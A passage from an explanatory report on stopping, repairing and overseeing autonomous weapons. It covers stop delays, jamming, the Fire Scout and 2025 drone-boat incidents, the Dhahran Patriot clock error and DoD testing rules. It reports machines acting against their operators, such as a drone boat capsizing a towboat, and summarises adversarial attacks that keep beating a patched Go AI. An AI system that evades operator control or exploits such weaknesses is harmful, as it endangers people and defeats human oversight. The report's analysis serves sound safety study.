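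Having people decide before the computer advises them seems more promising. *Autonomous Horizons* reports that decision aids do much better when they criticise a person's decision than when they recommend one beforehand. The computer can't steer a view the person has already formed, and it can then run quick simulations to look for flaws. In the Tornado case, the crew would have had to say what they thought the object was and why, and the computer would then have warned them if the evidence didn't fit. This takes time, so it can't work for weapons meant to act faster than people can decide.

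Simpler improvements would have helped in both of the wars described here. A conspicuous warning that readying the launchers would make them fire might have saved the F/A-18. An alarm that stayed on until a technician confirmed a lasting repair to IFF would have been harder to forget than a series of resets. Endsley recommends making changes of mode very obvious for this reason. But these remedies are easiest to think of after the accident, and Bainbridge warned that too many flashing red lights confuse people.

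Training can rebuild the skills that operators lose when they only monitor a system. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift or, if that is impractical, practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate a fault that they haven't thought of, so the training has to teach general ways of diagnosing a problem as well as set responses. Bainbridge also pointed out that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the most spending on training. A military that buys a self-reliant weapon to save on personnel may be reluctant to pay for that training.

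After the Gettysburg shootdown, the Navy began 15 training initiatives, according to TWZ. Shukla recommends large, realistic exercises in which crews practise with the units they will fight beside. Such exercises address the causes the investigators found, but it will be hard to tell whether they reduce mistaken engagements, because these were already rare.

Some researchers accept that people can't follow a capable machine closely and propose giving people a different job. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argue that as robots become more autonomous and each person has to look after more of them, people should command them rather than try to control them in detail. A commander would set a mission's purpose, limits and acceptable risk, as officers do with human subordinates, and then monitor progress.

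This is a realistic account of what one person can do with 20 drones, but command of that kind depends on mutual trust and a shared understanding of the task. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several of its principles. A human subordinate who is unsure of a target can radio back and ask, but a drone won't send a question if its network misclassifies an unfamiliar image with high confidence. The commander may then first learn of the error from people who were near the target.

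## Stopping a failing weapon in time

A drone may already be searching for its next target by the time a commander learns that it hit the wrong one. How much more harm it does depends on how soon someone can stop it and how much it can destroy in the meantime.

### Damage potential and delay

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the harm it can do before someone corrects it. He says this depends on how destructive each shot is, how fast the weapon fires, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long people take to step in. An intercontinental bomber with 40,000 pounds of bombs has a far higher damage potential than a small drone with a pistol, even if both choose their own targets. Common Dreams (2021) reports Scharre's comparison with a "runaway gun", a faulty machine gun that keeps firing after the gunner lets go of the trigger.

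Scharre gives no formula, but a simple model, meant only as an illustration, can show how these factors combine. Let T be the delay between the start of a fault and the moment the weapon stops. It includes the time people need to notice the fault, to understand it, to decide what to do and to get a command to the weapon. The weapon carries A shots and fires r of them per minute, always at wrong targets. If N weapons have the same fault, then:

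wrong engagements = N × (the smaller of A and r × T)

Suppose a drone carries eight missiles and fires one every two minutes. Its crew takes two minutes to notice that something is wrong, four to understand it, three to decide what to do and one to reach the drone. The total delay, T, is ten minutes, during which the drone makes five wrong engagements. If the crew has no link to the drone, the drone fires all eight missiles, and fifty such drones would make 400 wrong engagements.

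If the crew did have a link and could stop all 50 drones at once after ten minutes, the total would be 250. If they could stop only one drone a minute, it would be 388, because each drone runs out of missiles after 16 minutes and the crew would have stopped only six before then.

A faster response therefore helps only if it comes before the ammunition runs out. Cutting the delay from an hour to 20 minutes would prevent none of the five wrong engagements here, while cutting it from ten minutes to four would prevent three. An air defence launcher that fired its eight missiles five seconds apart would be empty within 40 seconds, before most crews could work out what was happening.

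Past accidents suggest that ten minutes is not a pessimistic figure for T. Scharre reports that the operators at Three Mile Island took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the stuck one. On Apollo 13, the astronauts heard a bang and felt a jolt, but they and the ground controllers still took 17 minutes to trace their strange instrument readings to an exploded oxygen tank.

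Those operators had to understand the fault before they could fix it, because nobody can switch off a hot reactor core or a spacecraft on its way to the Moon. A crew can order a weapon to hold fire without knowing why it is picking the wrong targets, so stopping a weapon is easier than repairing it, as long as holding fire is safe.

People can also react very quickly. On 17 April 1999, during the war over Kosovo, an American F-15E crew launched a missile at the reported position of a Serbian radar and steered it using the picture from its infrared sensor. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture was clear enough to show what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the missile into an empty field. The officer took about nine seconds to respond, but was guiding only that missile, by hand, and was already watching its picture. Someone supervising 20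 drones would first have to find the right screen.

### What approving each shot changes

A drone that waits for approval before each shot can make a wrong engagement only if a person also makes a mistake. Suppose the operator of the eight-missile drone halts it the first time they reject a target. If they approve half of the false targets, the drone will make about one wrong engagement on average in the first ten minutes (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 0.97), compared with five if it didn't need approval. If they approve 90% of them, the average is 3.7, which is only a modest improvement on five.

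This calculation treats each approval as independent. In practice, an operator who trusts a wrong label once will probably trust it again, so the result is more likely to be either no wrong engagements or all five.

Requiring approval for each shot has another advantage, which doesn't depend on the operator's judgement. If the operator looks away or the radio link fails, a drone that is merely supervised continues to fire, while one that needs approval stops. But the second drone also stops attacking real enemies, which may be unacceptable during a missile attack.

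Scharre argues that human involvement kept the Patriot errors of 2003 from becoming mass fratricide. A day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot radar locked onto an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar. Patriot batteries had also repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Scharre concludes that a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft.

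This inference is reasonable because the causes of the Tornado shootdown were common enough to recur, but nobody can test it. The precautions taken afterwards were also only partly effective, since a Patriot still shot down the F/A-18 after the batteries were put on standby.

### Four weapons with the same faulty seeker

Scharre imagines putting the same radar-hunting seeker into four weapons to show how much depends on the rest of the weapon. Two exist: the HARM missile, which a pilot fires at a known or likely radar, and the Harpy, which searches an area for one. The other two were hypothetical drones that could fire several missiles and return to base. One drone sends data on each target, perhaps with an image, to a person who approves or rejects the attack. The other attacks without a person's approval. In this scenario, the seeker starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy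 radars.

| Weapon | Time it can search | Wrong engagements it can make | What its operators can still prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | 1 | Further launches |
| Harpy | Over 2.5 hours | 1 | Further launches |
| Drone that needs approval | Hours | 1 for each mistaken approval | Every further shot |
| Drone that needs no approval | 8 to 24 hours | As many as it has missiles | Perhaps nothing until it returns |

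The HARM and the Harpy each have one warhead, but the Harpy can search for more than 33 times as long. Suppose an object that would fool the seeker comes into view on average once every ten hours. A HARM would then have a less than 1% chance of meeting one during its flight, and a Harpy about a 22% chance. The real difference is probably larger, because the pilot aims the HARM at a particular place and the Harpy covers more ground. The drone that needs no approval would meet an average of 2.4 such objects in a 24-hour flight, so the number of mistakes it makes may depend more on where it flies than on how many missiles it carries.

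Long flights also delay the discovery of a fault. If a crew launches a HARM every ten minutes, each one lands before the next takes off, so the crew has a chance to learn of a mistake and stop. If they launch Harpies at the same rate, 15 may be in the air by the time the first one hits something, and the crew may be unable to recall the others.

The Harpy is safer than the drones in one respect. Operators can't recover a Harpy after launch, so they will launch one only if they have decided to use force. A drone that can return is useful for patrols, even before a war has begun, and a faulty one that attacks during a crisis could start the fighting. Scharre adds that a weapon that no longer responds to commands can cause trouble without attacking anyone, because friendly forces have to stay away from it.

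Like the Harpy, the Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia could attack only once. For such weapons, the number of wrong engagements depends mostly on how many the operators launch before anyone discovers the fault. Cheap weapons are easier to launch in large numbers, so the limited damage each one can do may give a false sense of security.

### Jamming and the stop command

Operators of a distant weapon depend on a radio link, which an enemy can jam by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. Engineers therefore have to decide whether a weapon that loses its link will return to base, circle, land or carry on with its mission. If it does anything but carry on, an enemy can defeat it just by jamming the link, so armies have a strong reason to build weapons that continue the mission and can find their targets alone.

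But jamming may also block the command to stop. When a weapon loses its link and begins to choose its own targets, T becomes the time left in its flight. In the example of the eight-missile drone, wrong engagements rise from five to eight.

The war in Ukraine shows how strong this pressure is. In late 2025, The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* reported that Ukrainian soldiers were frustrated with Ghost, a reconnaissance drone from the American company Anduril, because it struggled when Russia jammed satellite navigation. By August 2026, Ukraine was increasingly using drones that can finish an attack after jamming cuts them off from the operator, according to an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment interviewed in 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026).

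Russia has moved in the same direction. Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*, describes long-range drones that navigate by comparing the ground below with stored pictures, so they depend less on satellite signals. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* reports that two jamming "domes" over Kyiv block drones that rely on GPS or radio control, but autonomous drones still strike the city. Russia can't recall a drone that ignores all radio signals, for the same reason that Ukraine can't jam it.

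Both reports about the Russian drones rely on the same Ukrainian defence adviser, Serhii Beskrestnov, and neither gives a reliable count of how many drones work this way. However, the reports are consistent with the wreckage from Zaporizhzhia, which had no antennas.

Jamming doesn't have to lead to full autonomy, however. Valle calls full autonomy perhaps technically possible, but hardly desirable militarily. Navigation is also separate from the control link, so a drone that finds its position from stored images instead of satellite signals could still carry a radio that receives orders.

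A stop command also contains much less data than a live video feed, so an operator can repeat it many times and may need only one copy to get through. Scharre similarly points out that a drone could seek approval by sending target data over a fairly slow link. Jamming therefore gives armies a good reason to stop relying on a pilot during the final approach, but a weaker reason to remove every means of calling a weapon back. They may still remove them all to save money, or because an enemy could try to forge the command.

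### A helicopter that flew the wrong way

Procedures for a lost link are also software, and they can fail just when the operators can't intervene. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing the Fire Scout, a 3,150-pound unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. About 75 minutes after take-off, the operators lost contact. According to FlightGlobal, the helicopter was programmed to return to base if this happened, but it turned north-west and entered the restricted airspace around Washington.

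The Navy Fire Scout helicopter flew 23 miles in the wrong direction and came within 40 miles of the capital. According to Security Magazine, its operators regained contact after half an hour. If the helicopter had kept flying towards the city at the same average speed, it would have arrived in less than an hour. The operators regained control by switching to another ground control station, then guided it home. The Navy grounded all six of its Fire Scouts.

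The Navy blamed a "software issue". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that a user's unfortunate action contributed. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy spokesman who told the New York Times that the return to base "did not happen as planned".

The helicopter was unarmed and nobody was hurt, so the incident is weak evidence of how often such failures happen. But it shows that a designer can't count on a return-to-base routine to make T short. The routine worked only if the software was sound, and the operators couldn't override it until they found another route to the aircraft. If nobody can control a machine, the last resort is to destroy it. Engadget's *MQ-8 Fire Scout UAV resists its human oppressors, joyrides over Washington DC* (2010) mentions that the US Air Force had to take down one of its own Reaper drones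 in Afghanistan in September 2009.

### Drone boats in 2025

In 2025 the US Navy ran unmanned-boat tests off California, many for Replicator, a Pentagon programme to acquire thousands of drones quickly. Several tests went wrong, each showing a different obstacle to stopping a machine.

In May the Navy tried to launch 30 boats running Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, but more than a dozen rejected their instructions and automatically idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, quoting a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that the drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels and that crews towed them in overnight, finishing at nine the next morning. The boats stopped themselves faster than any operator could have stopped them, which is a point in favour of automation, but other vessels could still have hit them while they drifted.

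On 23 June a drone boat suddenly accelerated while a towboat was pulling it out of the harbour, even though its autonomy software was supposed to be switched off. An extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026) says the software, from the defence contractor L3Harris, had a rule to keep 80 metres away from all other objects. The towboat was well inside that distance. The drone pulled from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. Then, for reasons nobody has explained, the drone turned back and sped towards the capsized boat.

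Another captain steered between the drone and the man in the water, and a third boat rescued the man only three minutes after the drone first accelerated. The towboat's captain had noticed the problem at once but had no way to take control of the drone. Investigators found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a command that released the safety lock on the autonomy mode. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* quotes the Navy calling this an "inadvertent command".

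A person's mistake started the problem, but the drone's software then carried out a series of manoeuvres that nobody had ordered. A boat without autonomy software might also have lurched forward if someone had started its engine by accident, but it probably wouldn't have crisscrossed and turned around. The case is therefore fairly good evidence that self-reliance can make a simple error harder to deal with. It also shows that reacting quickly doesn't help if the person who notices the problem doesn't have the controls.

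In July a boat stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix its software, a second drone boat hit it at speed and flew over its deck. From the video, The Maritime Executive identifies the stalled boat as probably a Corsair, built by Saronic, and the other, which seemed to continue on its course afterwards, as a boat from Saronic's rival BlackSea. A person with direct knowledge of the June and July incidents told Reuters that both resulted from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate autonomy software (*The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China*, published in Dawn, 2025).

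In August, two dozen boats lost their connection when the Starlink satellite network failed worldwide. *Exclusive-Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX* (Jeans, 2026) reports that the boats bobbed on the water and testing stopped for almost an hour. Stopping was a safe response in a test, but in a war an enemy could halt the whole group by interrupting the network. That risk would give the Navy a reason to make its next boats carry on without a connection.

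All these boats were being tested, which is meant to expose such faults, and Manson writes that the programme was not yet ready to put live ammunition on them. We can't tell from these failures how often armed boats would go wrong. But after the May test, four sailors warned of an "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" if nobody corrected the software configuration at once.

### When one fault affects every weapon

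Starlink's outage was a common-mode failure, in which one cause makes many systems fail together. Weapons that run the same software can fail this way even if they never communicate with each other.

Suppose an army has 1,000 weapons, each with a 0.001 probability of failing during a campaign. If they fail independently, one will fail on average. There is a 37% chance that none will, and a chance of about one in 10 million that ten or more will. Now suppose the only danger is a fault that all 1,000 share, and the campaign has a 0.001 probability of triggering it. There is then a 99.9% chance that no weapon fails and a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 do.

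Both cases average one failure, so a report that gave only the average would not show the difference. An army can usually recover from the loss of one weapon, or even one attack on its own side, but a thousand such failures at once might lose it the war. Yet in most campaigns the army with the shared fault would do slightly better than the other, and it would have little reason to suspect a problem.

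Real faults usually fall between these two cases. A network that misreads one kind of terrain might fail only in the 300 weapons flying over it, and a faulty sensor might affect one production batch. An enemy may also trigger a shared fault on purpose. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) discusses what decoy targets can achieve against self-guiding drones. A decoy that fools one of these drones will probably fool others with the same software.

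The Fukushima nuclear plant shows how wrong it can be to assume that backups fail independently. It had 13 backup generators. If each had had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about one in 10^23. In 2011 an earthquake cut off the plant's outside power and caused a tsunami. Waves more than 40 feet high came over the 30-foot flood walls and disabled 12 of the generators, many of them in low-lying areas.

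Scharre argues that people are less prone to mass failure because they differ from one another. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. The argument is strong, but people's errors aren't independent either. Crews who learn from the same manual, use the same displays and practise the same drills will share some habits. Patriot crews, for example, had all learned to react quickly and trust the system. However, a crew can hear about another crew's mistake over the radio and change what it does, whereas a weapon without a communications link will repeat the mistake.

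Common-mode failure makes 400 wrong engagements possible for the 50 drones without a link. If each drone had an independent 0.001 probability of failing, the chance that all 50 would fail together would be negligible. If they shared a fault, it would be 0.001. Removing the link and giving every drone the same software are separate decisions, but their effects multiply.

### Opposing systems at machine speed

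Two weapon systems can also escalate out of control when each responds to the other as designed. Suppose two rival drone fleets, each carrying 400 missiles in total, patrol a border. Each fleet detects a launch within a second and fires two missiles in response to each one. A sensor error causes one drone to fire. The other fleet responds with two missiles, the first with four, and the number keeps doubling. After ten seconds, both fleets have fired all their missiles. If each fleet had fired only one missile in response to each launch, the two would have fired 11 in total in the same time.

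The doubling is deliberately extreme, but it shows why testing one system alone isn't enough. Either fleet's engineers might think firing two missiles is a sensible response to one, since one of the two might miss. The danger comes from the two systems interacting, and neither side will show the other its software.

Scharre's main evidence comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, a selling program completed in 20 minutes a sale that would normally have taken several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and to each other, and prices fell. Other researchers have disputed this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. The analyses agree that automated trading at least made the crash worse.

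Trading is an imperfect comparison for war because a trade takes a fraction of a second, while a missile needs seconds or minutes to arrive and a drone may need hours. Each launcher also has a limited rate of fire. These limits give people more time to intervene than traders had, at least when the systems are far apart. Software agents that attack each other's computer networks don't have these limits, so the comparison fits them better.

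Markets also have a protection that armies lack. After the crash, regulators introduced more "circuit breakers", which halt trading when a price falls too fast. More than 1,000 of them tripped on one day in August 2015. Circuit breakers work because a regulator can impose the same pause on everyone.

A pause can be valuable even when only one side has it. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more missiles, and reported a malfunction. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. Nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, so it is uncertain whether he prevented a war. But he had minutes to think and could use knowledge that wasn't built into the warning system.

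Soviet leaders could have telephoned Washington to ask about the launch. As Scharre points out, they would have had little reason to believe the answer, because an attacker would also deny having fired. Commanders of rival drone fleets would have the same problem. Each could halt only their own drones, and the other fleet might still be firing.

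## Repairing a deployed system: patches, retraining and retesting

Stopping a weapon that has attacked the wrong target leaves the flaw in that weapon and in every identical one. To remove the flaw, engineers recover the records of the incident, reproduce the fault and find its cause. They then change the system, test the change, distribute it to the whole fleet and confirm that it works there.

### From incident to fixed fleet

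Suppose the base's gun has shot down the photographer's hobby drone, and 200 other bases have the same gun.

Engineers hardly need records for the automatic version, because they can fly another drone across the 500-metre line and watch the gun fire. Either the sensor misjudges distance and needs replacing, or 500 metres was a bad choice and a technician has to move the threshold.

For the automated version, engineers need the six readings and settings that the software used. If they enter the same values, the software will take the same path through its seven rules. They may find that a gust pushed the drone to 16 metres per second, so line 5 made the gun fire. They can raise the limit in that line from 15 to 20 and work out how this would change the response to an attack drone. If an attack drone was flying at 18 metres per second, the gun used to fire when the drone was 1,500 metres away,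 or 83 seconds from the base. With the new limit, the system would alert the crew at that distance and fire at 300 metres, or 17 seconds from the base.

For the autonomous version, the record has to include the camera image, the radar tracks and the version of the network. If the gun logged only "threat probability 0.3, fired", engineers can't replay the incident. With the image they can reproduce the 0.3, but they can't trace it to a line of code. They can cover parts of the image to see whether the number changes. If it falls to 0.1 when they cover the hanging camera, that object probably raised the number, though they still won't know which other hanging objects would have the same effect.

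They could leave the network alone and raise a number that people wrote, the penalty for shooting down a harmless drone. Raising it from 25 to 45 moves the firing threshold from 0.2 to 0.31 (45/145), so the gun would no longer fire at the hobby drone. It would also no longer fire at any attack drone that the network rates between 0.2 and 0.31. The alternative is to retrain the network.

The agent version needs the longest record: the written order, the stored notes, the result of every tool call and the exact version of the language model. Even with that record, a rerun may turn out differently, because language models usually generate each word partly at random. The agent may have fired because of its note about the slow quadcopter, the wording of the order, something in the model, or only because of these in combination. Engineers can delete the note and rerun the night a hundred times,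 but the results may not apply to the agents at the other 200 bases, which have stored different notes.

*Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making* (Stumborg, Roh and Rosen, 2021), a study for the US Navy, recommends keeping two sets of logs. The first records a system's inputs, actions and results in use, and the second records where its data, software and hardware came from before delivery. The second set is more important when a system has learned components, because the cause of an error may be a batch of training images from years earlier.

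The remaining steps differ as well:

| Step | Automatic | Automated | Autonomous | Intelligent agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change | Fit a new part or move the threshold | Edit a rule | Retrain the network or alter the costs | Alter the order, notes, tools or model |
| Test | Measure the firing distance | Rerun all 96 combinations | Run a large sample of old and new images | Rerun many whole nights, several times each |
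| Distribute | Send a technician to every gun | Send a small file | Send a new set of parameters | Send new instructions or a new model, and check each gun's notes |
| Confirm | Fly a drone across the line | Check the version and settings | Check the version and watch for errors in new conditions | Keep checking, because the notes keep changing |

Although the automatic gun is the easiest system to understand, others are easier to fix in large numbers because engineers can send them a file. Larger files take longer to send. If each of the classifier's 5 million parameters takes four bytes, a full set of new parameters is 20 megabytes, which a radio link carrying one megabit per second can deliver in under three minutes. A language model with 100 billion parameters at two bytes each is 200 gigabytes, which would take more than 18 days over the same link. Engineers would have to send only the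 changes or deliver the model on a disk.

### Dhahran, 1991: a known fault in readable code

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire at it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, traced the failure to a rounding error in the system's clock calculations (*Patriot Missile Defense*, 1992).

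When Patriot's radar first detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next, and the radar searches only that patch of sky, called the range gate. If the radar finds the object there, the computer treats it as a Scud. The prediction depends on the object's speed and the time.

The clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number, so the computer had to convert the count into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. GAO's figures fit a stored value that was too small by about 0.0000000954. After 100 hours the clock had counted 3.6 million tenths, so the calculated time was behind by 3,600,000 × 0.0000000954, or about 0.34 seconds. At the speed of roughly 2,000 metres per second that GAO's figures imply for a Scud, that put the range gate 687 metres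 off:

| Hours of continuous running | Error in the time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the gate had shifted by half its width and Patriot could no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours. Patriot's designers had expected it to be used in Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles, moving often and operating for only a few hours in one place, so the rounding error was harmless until the army began to use the system differently.

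The army almost missed the fault because it lacked records. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach external ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and on 11 February their data reached the American project office and showed a 20% shift after eight hours. The engineers found the cause and released corrected software on 16 February.

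The software then took ten days to reach Dhahran, because the army had to arrange air and ground transport in wartime. It arrived on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), based on army documents, gives 24 February as the date it reached Saudi Arabia. Both dates can be correct if the software took two days to reach Dhahran after entering the country.

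The crew could have avoided the failure without new software by restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. On 21 February the project office warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but it didn't say how long that was. Officials assumed that nobody ran a battery for that long. They could easily have estimated the limit from the Israeli data, since a 20% shift after eight hours implies a 50% shift after 20 hours.

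Dhahran is good evidence of how long a repair can take even under favourable conditions, when engineers can read the code, reproduce the fault and calculate its effect exactly. With a learned component, the repair would probably have taken much longer than the five days between the Israeli data and the corrected software, and the engineers would have been less sure that it was complete. Dhahran provides little evidence about whether self-reliance causes such faults, since a clock in a fully manual system could have the same error.

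### How retraining can break what worked

When a programmer changes one rule in the automated gun, the other rules stay as they were. But training a neural network on new images adjusts parameters that the network also uses for the old ones.

Suppose a very simplified version of the base's classifier gives every small quadcopter a threat probability of 0.1 and adds 0.2 if something like a grenade hangs underneath. Engineers retrain it on pictures of hobby drones carrying cameras until it adds only 0.05. The score of the photographer's drone falls from 0.3 to 0.15, below the firing threshold of 0.2. But so does the score of a quadcopter carrying a real grenade, and the gun no longer fires at it.

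If the engineers train only on new images, the network may lose abilities that nobody meant to remove. Researchers call this forgetting. The usual remedy is to mix old images in with the new ones. This works only if somebody has kept the old images, and a military that bought a finished network may never have had them.

A retrained network can score better overall and still make new errors. Suppose the old network misclassifies 500 of 10,000 test images and the retrained one misclassifies 400. The new network may have corrected 300 of the old errors and made 200 new ones. Crews who had learned where the old network went wrong would then trust the new one in some cases where it is wrong. Testers have to compare the two versions image by image to find the new errors.

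Uneven new data can cause similar harm, as it did in Shaya's radar experiments when the added images left out one type of vehicle. Engineers who rush to add pictures of only the vehicle involved in an accident could create the same imbalance.

### Three attempts to patch a Go program

A patch may also fix only the known failure. The board game Go provides a well-documented case. The program KataGo plays Go far better than any person, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a strategy that reliably beats it. The attacker gets KataGo to form a ring of stones that the program wrongly treats as safe, then captures the ring. One of the researchers learned to do this by hand and beat several superhuman programs.

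KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions typical of the attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found that the retrained program never lost to the original attacker. They then trained the attacker further against the retrained program, using 8% of the computing power that had gone into the defence. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with only a slight variant of the old strategy.

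Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. The developers added positions from the newer attacks to KataGo's training. A further variant of the ring attack still won 56% of its games, even when KataGo took 65,536 search steps before each move.

Tseng and colleagues also ran a longer experiment, training an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender lost only a few per cent of its games against the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included games from every round. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computing power, beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search setting. Replacing KataGo's network with one of a different design didn't remove the weakness either.

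The variants of the ring attack look almost the same to a person, and a novice can learn to defend against all of them from a short explanation. KataGo, however, needed new training for each one. If an army retrains its drones to ignore one type of decoy, the same decoy in a new shape could still fool them.

The comparison makes retraining look somewhat worse than it would be in most wars. The attackers could play as many practice games as they liked against the exact program they were trying to beat. An enemy would need a copy of a weapon's software, though it can recover one from wreckage, as seems to have happened in Ukraine. Retraining also helped somewhat, since the defended programs were harder to beat when they searched for longer. The results are from 2024 and cover one family of programs, so they don't rule out better methods of patching networks today.

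### What US policy requires after a change

The main American rules on retesting are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. After a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, any change to it must undergo "appropriate" checks that critical safety features still work. Testers should use automated tools wherever they can. They must also look for new operating states, which are conditions the system can be in, such as "tracking" or "holding fire". The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of each new state. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

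These rules fit automated systems well. If engineers add a "warn first" mode to the base's gun, they can list the new state and every way into and out of it. Retraining the classifier adds no new states or routes between them, yet it can change which drones move the gun from "tracking" to "firing". The general duty to check every change still applies, but the directive lets officials decide how much testing is appropriate.

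Before a weapon that needs senior approval enters service, the directive also requires officials to verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. This is sensible, though the Go experiments suggest that testers should also check whether a fix holds against variants of the problem.

A modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from what officials approved. The directive sets no threshold for how much retraining counts as substantial. The deputy defence secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need. The base's gun would probably never need a review, because supervised defences like it are exempt.

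### Fewer people to check the tests

Much of this depends on the testing director's office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut more than half its staff. According to the order, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, the office performed "redundant, nonessential, non-statutory functions" and slowed the delivery of weapons.

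According to GAO figures in a letter from Senator Warren's office (2026), the testing office went from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 after the reorganisation, and the number of programmes on its oversight list fell from 265 to 173. That left one civilian post for nearly every six programmes, compared with one for about every two before. Contractors also work for the testing office, so this ratio may overstate the loss of capacity. But GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. GAO also found that the reorganisation had simplified some procedures.

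The office's oversight is most limited in the fastest-moving programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the office's oversight list included just 15 programmes on a fast-track route for new weapons, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. GAO warned that troops could receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

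The armed services still test patched weapons themselves, but the cuts leave fewer outsiders to check whether those tests are hard enough. Outside checks matter more for a retrained network than for an edited rule, because anyone can read the rule, but judging a network depends on which images the testers chose. The order's supporters do have a point about delay. If a reviewer adds a month to every repair, troops spend that month with the faulty version or without the weapon.

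Testing can also become faster without becoming weaker. In one report, GAO recommended that the Pentagon involve testers earlier, test in repeated small steps and use "digital twins", computer models of a particular weapon. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. A digital twin of the Patriot at Dhahran could have revealed its clock error by simulating 100 hours of operation overnight, provided it reproduced the system's 24-bit arithmetic.

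### Who may alter a supplier's model

A military that owns its gun's source code can make its own repairs. If the gun depends on a company's language model, perhaps only the company can change how the model behaves. The company may also change the model without being asked. A new version that is better at most tasks could still respond differently to the note about the slow quadcopter, and earlier tests of the agent would no longer show how it behaves.

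The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a revision of Directive 3000.09, also orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary is able to disable, degrade or "materially modify" an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a company from changing a model, but the company keeps the technical ability to change it for as long as it runs the model on its own computers. The military would have to hold its own copy to remove that ability.

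The rule makes repair more predictable because the tested version stays in place until the government accepts a new one. It also makes repair slower, since a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault can't immediately correct it or switch the system off. The wording could even be read to mean that approval can excuse only modification, so that suppliers may have no means of disabling a system at all. The White House's summary of the memorandum, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), applies the prior-approval condition to all three actions, which seems the more natural reading.

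Suppliers and the Pentagon may also disagree about how a model may be used. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. A military in such a dispute can't assume that the supplier's engineers will help repair a weapon that contains the model.

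To reduce dependence, the memorandum calls for buying models from several companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes a government that is "no longer in control of the core technology" and uses its position as a buyer to influence the firms that control it. A second supplier helps if the first withdraws, but its model will respond differently to the same order and notes, so testers would have to treat the agent as a new system.

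### Faster repairs

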